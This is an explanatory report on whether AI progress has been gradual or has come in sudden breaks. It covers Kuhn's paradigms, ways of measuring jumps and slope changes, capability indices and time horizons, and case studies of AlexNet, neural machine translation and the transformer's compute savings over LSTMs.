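# Gradual change and sudden breaks in AI progress, from GPT-4 in 2023 to the systems of 2027

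## What continuous and discrete mean for AI progress

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, could write a short program from a user's description. A coding agent of 2026 can take a bug report for a large codebase, find the relevant files, and keep editing them and running the tests until the tests pass, work that would take a skilled person hours. This is a large change, but no single date marks it, because dozens of models came out in between and many were only somewhat better than the one before.

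People who study AI draw opposite lessons from its recent progress. Some see many small changes that added up, and expect the next few years to continue the last few. Others see a handful of breaks, in which a new design replaced an old one, and think the future depends on when the next break comes. They disagree partly about facts, but a good part of the disagreement comes from the word "continuous", which can describe how engineers arrive at a design, how well the systems perform, or how fast performance rises. Progress can be continuous in one of these senses without being continuous in the others.

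The systems in this report are neural networks, large mathematical functions made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes a result on. Training sets the weights. It starts with arbitrary values, compares the network's output with the right answer on one example after another, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Almost all current language models use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017.

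Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet. Post-training is all later training, including training on human preferences between answers and on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers can raise it by making the network larger, training it on more text, or both.

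### Paradigms, in Kuhn's sense and in looser ones

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern meaning in 1962. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, summarises it as the set of theories and methods that a research community accepts as its guide to inquiry. A paradigm comes with exemplars, which are model solutions that show researchers what a problem looks like and what counts as solving it. Newton's laws of motion served as exemplars in physics. Most of the time scientists work out the details of the paradigm, which Kuhn called normal science. When anomalies that the accepted methods cannot handle pile up, a crisis follows and the community moves to a new set of methods.

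Dhar divides AI since the late 1960s into four paradigms. In expert systems, people wrote down an expert's knowledge as if-then rules. In machine learning, programs found the rules in curated data instead. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, removed the need for people to describe images or sounds in terms a program could use. The fourth paradigm uses large pretrained models that each serve many purposes. Dhar attributes each change to a bottleneck. Expert systems, for instance, stalled because getting reliable rules from experts could take years.

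AI researchers often use "paradigm" for much smaller changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) calls the rise of reasoning models a paradigm shift. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out long working before it answers. It is still a pretrained neural network, so it would fall inside the fourth paradigm on Dhar's list. A workable middle sense of the word is the methods and assumptions that most researchers in a field share at a given time. Even with this definition, people who agree on all the facts about reasoning models can disagree on whether a paradigm ended.

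Kuhn's concept of paradigm change also doesn't predict how AI performance will change. In *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn's Model*, Kindi denies that Kuhn was advancing an empirical hypothesis, which would need support from many cases in the history of science. Whether or not that reading is right, a paradigm change is a change in what researchers do and take for granted. How much and how quickly their systems improve has to be measured separately.

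### Breaks in design and breaks in performance

An exchange on the forum LessWrong in March 2025 shows how easily the two are conflated. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) predicted that none of the known ways of improving language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability. Ruthenis expected someone to eventually find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, which might be a slight change to the existing architecture or something wholly new. Human extinction would follow by default within a year of the discovery, Ruthenis predicted.

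Some readers answered that language models had improved through many small changes and might reach AGI the same way. Ruthenis replied that gradual search only works in a space where every point along the way is useful. He argued that evolution has such a space in DNA and neural network training has one in the network's weights, but technology has none. Nobody reached the aeroplane by adjusting carriages, he said, and the step from the simplest neural networks to the transformer was not gradual either. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, was among those who disagreed. Several separate inventions lay between the simplest networks and the transformer. Readers also argued more generally that progress can be smooth without a continuous space of designs, as long as many independent improvements exist and each is small.

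The exchange split into two questions. One was whether technologies that attract heavy investment tend to improve in jumps. The other was whether a technology from a different line of development often displaces the leading one. Ruthenis withdrew his claim that no continuous space of technologies exists, but still held that the best technology for a purpose often comes from outside the previously leading line. Cars, for example, displaced horses but did not come from horse breeding. His opponents could accept this and still point out that the first cars were only a little better than horses.

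A field has design continuity when each new system is a modest modification of the one before it. It has performance continuity when measured results stay close to the trend set by earlier results, however much the design changes. The shift from the horse to the car broke design continuity but perhaps not performance continuity.

Ruthenis guessed at why that combination might be common. A new approach tends to look promising in theory but work badly at first. People tinker with prototypes, and the market adopts the new technology as soon as it is marginally better than the old one. Suppose the established method scores 100 and gains 10 points a year, while a newcomer scores 60 and gains 20 points a year. After four years both score 140. Users who always pick the better system switch at that point and see no jump, although the underlying design has changed completely. They do see their systems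 start to improve twice as fast.

The guess holds only if early versions of the newcomer exist and someone keeps paying for them while they are worse. Some technologies have no poor early version. A nuclear chain reaction either sustains itself or does not, and the first working bomb was far more powerful than any chemical explosive. Everyone else would also see a jump if a company improved a new system in private until it was well ahead. The examples in the exchange show that designs can change abruptly while performance improves smoothly, but the participants picked them to make a point. Finding out how often this happens would require counting cases across many technologies.

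### Jumps, slopes and how to size them

Performance can depart from a trend in two ways. A level jump is a one-off rise above the earlier trend line, after which progress resumes at its old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. The table shows how a score that has gained 10 points a year could change when something new arrives after year 2.

| Year | Old trend | Level jump of 20 points | Slope doubles |
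|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 150 | 140 |
| 4 | 140 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 150 | 170 | 180 |

The two cases have the same score in year 4, so an observer who saw only that year's result could tell that performance was above the old trend but not which case had occurred. By year 5 the scores differ by 10 points, and the gap grows every year after that. A slope change can therefore look modest at first but matter far more in the end.

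AI Impacts, a research project that has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. It divides the distance between the new result and the trend by the trend's previous yearly gain. The 20-point jump in the table is worth two years. If the score had been rising by 40 points a year, the same jump would be worth six months. Using years as the unit makes it possible to compare jumps in technologies as different as ships and software.

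The method still requires someone to choose how to extend the old trend. Suppose a quantity goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years and then reaches 32 the next year. Someone who extends the last year's gain of 4 expects 12, so the extra 20 is a jump of five years at 4 a year. Someone who extends the doubling expects 16, so the one extra doubling is a jump of one year.

Researchers also measure a new training method by how much compute it saves. If the old method reaches a given result with compute C and the new one reaches it with C/f(C), the new method's compute-equivalent gain is f(C). For example, a method that needs a third as much compute has a gain of 3.

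Small gains of this kind multiply. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to a fixed level of prediction error on eight processors. Training took the equivalent of 45 minutes in early 2024 and 3 minutes by January 2025, a factor of 15. Contestants made at least a dozen separate changes to the code, including to the optimiser, the attention mechanism and the number format. A dozen changes that each cut the remaining time by a fifth would give nearly that factor. The factor of 15 is only a rough guide to the reduction in compute, because the contest measures time and some of the changes make better use of the chips without reducing the amount of computation.

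The C in f(C) matters because a method may save a factor of 2 in a small training run and a factor of 20 in a large one. Its benefit is then scale-dependent. An equation from Ho and colleagues shows what this does to a trend:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If an improvement raises b by Δb and leaves k unchanged, setting the old and new capability equal and solving for compute shows that the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k) at every scale. When compute grows by a constant factor each year, capability rises in a straight line, and a single rise in b shifts that line up once, which is called a level jump. An improvement that raises k makes the line steeper, because each further increase in compute adds more capability. Such an improvement may look unimpressive in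 the small experiments where researchers first try it.

Ho and colleagues use this equation to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The estimate ranges from no saving to a factor of 50, depending on which family of Meta's Llama models they use to estimate k. They also assume that k stays fixed over time, which they had too little data to test. A steeper line doesn't prove that anyone had a new idea, because companies will also produce one if they start to increase their spending faster.

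### The scale on the vertical axis

All of this takes for granted a number that stands for capability. The usual raw material is benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. A single benchmark covers a narrow range: weak models all score near zero on it, and strong ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one score per model from many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues set out the method, which rests on one equation:

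score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own α, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. When α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. The team estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can therefore be compared on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as scores from other models link their benchmarks.

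The equation does not determine the scale's zero or unit. For example, adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves its predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 2.65. The public index uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

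METR's time horizon measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It doesn't depend on how long the model itself takes. A model with a one-hour horizon, for example, succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person an hour.

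The ECI of the best models rises in roughly a straight line, while their time horizon in minutes rises faster and faster. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that both trends show the same progress on different scales. Ho and colleagues had already found that one can be converted into the other fairly well, with the horizon in minutes roughly equal to exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58). This formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 about three hours. Equal steps in capability multiply the horizon by equal factors, so the horizon grows exponentially when capability rises steadily.

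Neither chart can show which picture is right. That would take a scale on which a unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature, and Lewis holds that nobody has one for AI. He shows the problem with treating minutes as such a scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was about 1.3 steps, compared with about eight from one minute to 293. Most readers will find the description in doublings more sensible, but that is a judgement about what capability means, not a result of the measurements.

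The scale used to measure progress can also create a break. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in how fast the best models were improving and found one around April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. METR's researchers had found a similar speed-up in time horizons, but Lewis suggests that the two measures may share a fault, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seemed. From 2024 on, benchmark makers released many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that the newest models were gaining fastest. Those tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests did.

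METR's task set also joins two different kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single short actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs that chain many actions. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step job 35% of the time; at 95% per step, it completes 60%. Steady improvement on single steps would therefore make scores rise steeply once models reached the longer jobs, and METR's raw scores do begin to rise faster at about that point.

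Lewis calls his own evidence for the shared fault far from conclusive. Taking logarithms, or any other smooth relabelling of the axis, can bend a straight line into a curve but cannot remove a sharp corner, because the ratio of the slope just after the corner to the slope just before it stays the same. So a real corner comes either from the AI systems or, as Lewis proposes, from a corner in the measuring instrument. The charts also make the existence of a corner look more certain than it is. The speed-up fell just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues had set as their threshold, and their detector reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. The 2024 speed-up is a reasonable reading of both series, but the agreement between them supports it less than it seems to.

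A benchmark's scale can also hide a break. When models already score 97%, a leap in ability can barely raise the score, and when every model scores zero, the score doesn't show whether they are improving. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking concrete milestones instead of a single overall number, and checking the units first when using benchmarks. But milestones can make smooth progress look sudden, because a system that improves gradually still reaches each one on a particular day.

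Three questions therefore need separate answers for any episode in AI's history, from the image-recognition networks of 2012 to the coding agents of 2026. Did the design change abruptly, or did the new system come from modest changes to the old one? Did measured performance jump above its earlier trend, and if so, by how many years of progress at the previous rate? Did the rate of progress change, and if so, did the change last long enough, on more than one scale, to distinguish it from a one-off gain?

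## Neural networks replace hand-built systems in image recognition and translation, 2012 to 2016

Between 2012 and 2016, neural networks replaced systems with many hand-built parts in image recognition and machine translation. Most image recognition researchers switched within a year of a single contest result. In translation, Google's production system followed the first competitive research systems by about two years. The designs changed completely in both fields and the gains were large, so this shift is the strongest candidate since 2012 for a break in both design and performance.

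### Designed features and learned ones

The contest was the ImageNet challenge, which ran every year from 2010. Organisers gave each team about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested the programs on new photographs. Each test photograph had one correct label, and a program could offer five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of test photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

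*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the leading entries of 2010 and 2011, which worked in stages. A program first described many small patches of the photograph, using a formula that researchers had designed by hand. The best-known formula, SIFT, records how strongly brightness changes in each direction within a patch. The program then combined the patch descriptions into one summary of the whole photograph. A common kind of summary, the Fisher vector, records how the patches differ on average from a set of typical patches. Finally, a classifier scored each category by multiplying each number in the summary by a weight and adding up the results. The programs learned the typical patches and the classifier's weights from the training photographs, but they could not learn a better way to describe a patch, because the formula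 was fixed.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced all these stages with one convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million weights and took the raw colour values of the pixels as input. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and computes the same weighted sum at every position. For example, a filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half responds wherever the image has a vertical edge. The next layer applies its own filters to these responses, so it can pick out combinations of edges, and later layers can pick out larger shapes.

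AlexNet learned its filters during training, along with all its other weights, instead of using filters designed by people. Even the first layer therefore came to measure whatever helped to tell the categories apart. The team trained the network on graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. They also used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

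### How large the 2012 jump was

The best top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet reached 16.4% in 2012, or 15.3% with extra training images. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used Fisher vectors, had 26.2%, so AlexNet's margin without the extra images was 9.8 percentage points. Luck in the choice of test photographs cannot explain a margin that large, because Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the 99.9% confidence interval for each score at about half a point either way.

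The older methods had cut the error by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. Another year at that rate would have brought it to 23.4%. AlexNet's error was 7.0 points lower than that, which equals 2.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump equals about four years of progress if the error is assumed to fall by a constant percentage each year, and nearly six if the reciprocal of the error is assumed to rise steadily. AI Impacts (2020) found the same three sizes in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. It concluded that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years on any of the three scales, and called the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous".

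Two data points are a very weak baseline. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point lower, the jump on the raw error scale would equal 1.5 years of progress, and if it had been one point higher, 6.4 years. The 2012 runner-up, which also used the older methods, did slightly worse than the best 2011 entry. A straight line through all three results falls by only one point a year, and AlexNet was about nine years ahead of that line.

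The test also changed. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. Those removed in 2011 included some, such as "New Zealand beach", in which a program could not easily mark the object's position. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the scores comparable, because the numbers of categories and images stayed about the same. But a small change in difficulty could account for part of the 2.4-point gain behind all these estimates. AlexNet was clearly ahead of the old trend, probably by several years, but the data don't support a more exact figure.

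The results that followed say more about the rate of progress.

| Year | Best top-5 error | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |

The error fell by 9.4 percentage points in 2012 and then by 4.7, 5.0 and 3.1 over the next three years. That looks like a level jump followed by progress somewhat faster than the old 2.4 points a year. In proportional terms, however, 2012 does not stand out from the years after it, and the series shows a slope change that began that year, with no separate jump. A steady fall of 39% a year from 2011 to 2015 would have put the 2012 error at 15.7%, a little better than AlexNet's actual result. AI Impacts prefers proportional scales for this kind of data, reasoning that cutting an error from 50% to 49% should be easier than halving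 an error of 2%.

Progress sped up partly because more people were working on the problem. The contest attracted 21 teams in its first three years combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. Most of the 2013 entries already used convolutional networks. The better of the human annotators who tried the task had an error of 5.1%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and the 2015 winner beat that. Error kept falling quickly and the best result reached 2.25% by 2017, which left little for the test to measure. The organisers then retired the classification contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

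### From phrase tables to a single translation network

Before neural networks took over, the best translation programs were phrase-based. Such a program kept a large table of short phrases and their possible translations, each with a probability estimated from texts that people had already translated. To translate a sentence, it split the sentence into phrases, looked up candidates for each, and searched for the combination with the highest total score:

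score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

One feature measured how probable the phrase matches were, and another measured how fluent the result was in the target language. Developers built these components separately, then chose the weights w to maximise BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Neural networks already had a minor role in this design. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) notes that developers had used them for years to re-rank the candidate translations that a phrase-based program produced.

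In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) translated without a phrase table. They used recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and update a fixed-size list of numbers after each word. One network converted the English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and another generated the French translation from them word by word. Five such systems working together scored 34.8 BLEU on a public English-to-French test, compared with 33.3 for a standard phrase-based program and 37.0 for the best phrase-based system. A simple change, feeding in the English words in reverse order, raised a single system's score from 25.9 to 30.6.

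Compressing a sentence of any length into one fixed-length list of numbers was an obvious weak point. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed it with attention, a mechanism that later became central to the transformer. Their network kept a separate list of numbers for each source word. Before writing each French word, it gave every source position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and used the weighted average of the lists. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", most of the weight went first to "Area" and then moved back one word at a time. The network learned the weights along with its other parameters, without labels showing which words corresponded. It scored 28.5 on the full test, against 33.3 for the phrase-based program, but its vocabulary was limited to 30,000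 words in each language. On sentences containing only known words, it scored 36.2 against the phrase-based program's 35.6.

Neural systems narrowly passed the best phrase-based system soon afterwards. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) credit a follow-up by Luong, Sutskever and others with perhaps the first win, by 0.5 BLEU. The follow-up handled rare words, which earlier networks had to leave untranslated. By 2016 the best neural results on the same test were above 40. The series includes only one phrase-based score, 37.0 in 2014, so it can't show how many years of earlier progress the gain represents. It does show that neural systems started out behind, caught up and then moved ahead.

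Google's own system combined many of the intervening improvements. It used attention and 16 recurrent layers, eight to process the source sentence and eight to produce the translation. Shortcuts between layers, which had also helped the 2015 ImageNet winner, made it possible to train a network that deep. The system split rare words into common fragments and used low-precision arithmetic to translate faster. Training one model for the public test took six days on 96 graphics processors, or 576 processor-days, compared with about 80 processor-days for Sutskever and colleagues.

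### What Google's human evaluation found

Wu and colleagues used human ratings as well as BLEU, which can rise without people rating the translations any higher. In one of their experiments, extra training aimed directly at BLEU raised the score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. For the main evaluation, they drew 500 random sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each language pair. Raters fluent in both languages saw translations of each sentence by Google's existing phrase-based system, the neural system and a human translator side by side, and scored each from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

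| Language pair | Share of gap closed | Human | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 87% | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 |
| French to English | 83% | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 |
| English to French | 64% | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 |
| Spanish to English | 63% | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 |
| Chinese to English | 60% | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 |
| English to Chinese | 58% | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 |

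The paper's headline figure, a 60% average reduction in translation errors, is the share of the gap between the phrase-based system's score and the human score that the neural system closed. It is not based on a count of errors. From Chinese to English, for example, the neural system gained 0.569 of the 0.942 points that separated the phrase-based system from human translators. The gap to a perfect score of 6 shrank by 25% to 49%, depending on the language pair.

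The test was also easy, since it used isolated and fairly simple sentences, and Wu and colleagues left harder passages and longer texts for later. The ratings were noisy. Human translations averaged only about 5, and Wu and colleagues dispute some of the ratings they print. In one example, the neural system turned a dog walker into a dog sled and scored 2, while the phrase-based version scored 6 despite grammatical mistakes and a changed meaning. Google was also evaluating its own product. Even so, the neural system won by a clear margin in all six translation directions, so a substantial improvement is well supported, even if "60%" is more precise than the measurements justify.

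### What an observer could have predicted

AlexNet relied on much older methods. Kunihiko Fukushima described a layered network of this general type in 1980, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. A University of Amsterdam team had already used a graphics processor in the ImageNet contest, to train a conventional classifier for its 2011 entry. Image collections, by contrast, had grown abruptly. Caltech 101, a standard collection from 2004, typically provided 15 to 30 training images for each of 101 categories. In 2010, PASCAL VOC, the leading contest before ImageNet, had 19,737 images, while ImageNet's first contest had 1,461,406, about 74 times as many. A network of AlexNet's size, with 60 million weights, would probably have memorised the smaller collections without learning much that carried over to new photographs.

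Someone extending the trend in winning scores in late 2011 would have predicted an error rate of about 23.5% for 2012, seven points too high. In 2011, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had won a traffic-sign recognition contest with convolutional networks trained on graphics processors, so an observer could reasonably have expected such networks to do well on ImageNet too. But no deep network had come near the top of the ImageNet contest before, so there was no trend from which to predict 16%. The inputs had accumulated over years, but their combined effect appeared in the contest results in one step because nobody had yet entered a network of that size.

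The change in translation was easier to foresee than the one in image recognition, at least by 2015. In September 2013, neural attempts going back to the 1990s had all had limited success, and a new one by Kalchbrenner and Blunsom was still less accurate than phrase-based systems. AlexNet was a reason to take neural translation seriously, but not to expect it to nearly match phrase-based systems within a year. By September 2015, a year before Google's paper, neural systems were slightly ahead on the public test. The open questions were practical. Neural translation was slow, mishandled rare words and sometimes skipped part of a sentence, and no one had published a systematic comparison with a production system trained on 100 to 1,000 times more text.

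Those practical problems also made the change look more sudden to users than to researchers. Google kept the phrase-based system until the neural one was fast and reliable enough for a public service. By then the neural system translated much better, and users received about two years of research progress in one update.

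## The transformer replaces recurrent networks

Google's 2016 translation system processed text with recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with the transformer. Both designs are neural networks that learn from text in the same way, so the change was smaller than the switch from phrase tables to neural networks. Its effect on performance is harder to measure, because the transformer saves a moderate amount of compute in small training runs but appears to save more in larger ones. As runs get larger, a single invention like this can look like years of steady progress.

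### How an LSTM and a transformer read text

The usual recurrent network before 2017 was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Like other recurrent networks, it keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, its state, and updates every entry after each token (a word or a fragment of one):

new value = keep × old value + write × candidate

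The network computes all three factors from the current token and its own previous output, and keep and write always lie between 0 and 1. An entry with keep at 1 and write at 0 passes through unchanged, so an LSTM can carry a fact such as "the subject is plural" across many words. But keep has to stay very close to 1, because at 0.9 only half a percent of the original value is left after 50 tokens. The state also has a fixed length, the weakness that had led Bahdanau and colleagues to add attention.

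A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token, and each token can draw on the others directly through self-attention. Each layer multiplies a token's list by three learned tables of weights to get three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The layer then compares the token's query with every token's key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. This gives one score per token, and the scores decide how much of each token's value to use:

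output = softmax(query · keys / √d) × values

The number of components in a query vector is d. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose the current token is "it", and the scores for "dog", "barked" and "the" are 3, 1 and 0 after dividing by √d. The weights are then 84%, 11% and 4%, and most of what "it" receives comes from "dog". In a language model, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because the model has to predict the later ones.

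The two designs differ most in training, when the whole text is available in advance. An LSTM cannot compute its state after token 1,000 until it has computed the 999 states before it, one after another. A transformer layer processes all 1,000 tokens at once with a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very fast. Developers can therefore use many more processors at once on the same text. This advantage disappears when the model generates text, because each new token then depends on the previous one in both designs.

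Self-attention also shortens the path between distant tokens. In an LSTM, information from the first token goes through 999 updates to reach the thousandth, while in a transformer it gets there in one step. But the computation self-attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that a self-attention layer takes about n²d operations for n tokens, each represented by d numbers, compared with nd² for a recurrent layer. With d at 512, a 70-token sentence takes about 2.5 million operations per layer with self-attention and 18 million with recurrence. At 5,000 tokens, self-attention takes about ten times as many operations as recurrence.

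### What was new in 2017

Most of the transformer's parts already existed. Bahdanau and colleagues had added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014. Other researchers had since applied attention within a single text, for tasks such as reading comprehension and summarisation, and a few had used it without a recurrent network. Some translation systems had replaced recurrence with convolutions, partly so that they could process all positions in parallel. The transformer also reused a 2016 method for keeping each layer's numbers in a standard range, shortcuts between layers, and the division into one network that reads the source sentence and another that writes the translation. Self-attention was itself a small step from attention. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, a 2022 tutorial, presents it as the older mechanism applied to one sequence instead of two.

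Vaswani and colleagues removed both recurrence and convolution. Self-attention alone does not account for word order, so they marked each token's position with a pattern of sine and cosine values, though learned position markers worked about as well. They divided the attention scores by √d because large scores make learning stall. They also split attention into several parallel heads, each with its own weights, so that each could capture a different relation between words. With only one head, the translation score was 0.9 BLEU lower than with the best setting.

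On the public English-to-German test, the larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, 2.0 points above the best earlier combination of several systems. From English to French, the paper's abstract gives 41.8, half a point above the best earlier combination, but the results section gives 41.0, slightly below it. The savings in compute were larger than the gains in quality. Training took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, roughly a fiftieth of what the best earlier French combination had used. A single copy of Google's 2016 system had used the same compute on German and scored 24.6.

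In the LessWrong exchange about breaks in design, Kwa allowed that one part of the path to the transformer, the move from the LSTM, could count as a single step. Others doubted even that, because attention and self-attention came earlier and the 2017 paper combined several ideas. The history supports their account of where the ideas came from. But small adjustments to a working LSTM's weights or settings cannot turn it into a transformer. Someone had to remove its central component, recurrence, and find that the rest worked better without it. In that narrower sense, the design did break in 2017.

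### Prediction error before and after the switch

Language modelling provides a longer record of performance than translation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

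Kwa argued that a chart of perplexity over time shows no jump when transformers arrive. He saw at most a change in slope, of less than a factor of two, and thought a change in how the chart's makers measured perplexity might explain even that. A statistical test gives his reading some support. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how fast training methods improved before and after various dates. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the other dates they tried, from 2016 to 2020, showed only slight differences. They concluded that the evidence for a drastic speed-up was not strong. They had little data from before 2017, so the test could easily have missed a smaller speed-up.

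LSTMs also improved predictably with scale, so predictable scaling did not begin with the transformer. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, published six months after the transformer paper, Hestness and colleagues (2017) found that the loss of LSTM language models followed a power law. Under a power law, each doubling of an input, such as training data, cuts the loss by the same percentage, and the exponent determines that percentage. Hestness and colleagues also found that changing the architecture had little effect on the exponent. If that held for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the transformer would save the same share of compute in a run of any size.

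### Experiments with small LSTMs and transformers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) first tested the smaller inventions. They ran ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million weights, changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
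| Normalising numbers before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position markers instead of the sine pattern | 1.44 |
| A newer type of unit (SwiGLU) instead of an older one (GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09 |
| Different schedules for the step size | under 1.05 |

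The gains were small, and their combined effect was less than the product of the separate gains. Undoing four changes at once made the transformer 1.33 times less efficient, compared with the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9 instead of the predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, would raise the total to about 76. Earlier research had found a gain in the tens of thousands.

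Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same collection of web text. The team tuned the step size separately for each design. Some transformers had modern components and others had components close to those of 2017. For each design, the team took the lowest loss at each level of compute and subtracted 1.9 for the irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove because text is not fully predictable. They fitted a power law to what remained. The modern and older transformers had nearly the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, but the LSTM's was only 0.067.

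The transformer's advantage therefore depends on the loss threshold or compute budget used for the comparison. To reach a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible part, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a stricter threshold of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

Earlier studies disagree about whether this difference in exponents is real. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues, as well as work on translation that found little effect of architecture. They also cite a study of speech models in which transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs. They admit that their LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning, because researchers have published very little on how to scale them.

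### Why the gain grows with compute

Let C be the training compute, and suppose that the loss above the irreducible part is aC^(−α) for an LSTM and bC^(−β) for a transformer. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain, f(C), makes the two losses equal:

b × (C/f)^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

Solving for f gives:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain rises with C for as long as both power laws hold. The ratio α/β also sets how fast the gain rises, so a small error in either exponent can cause a large error in the gain estimated at scales far from the data.

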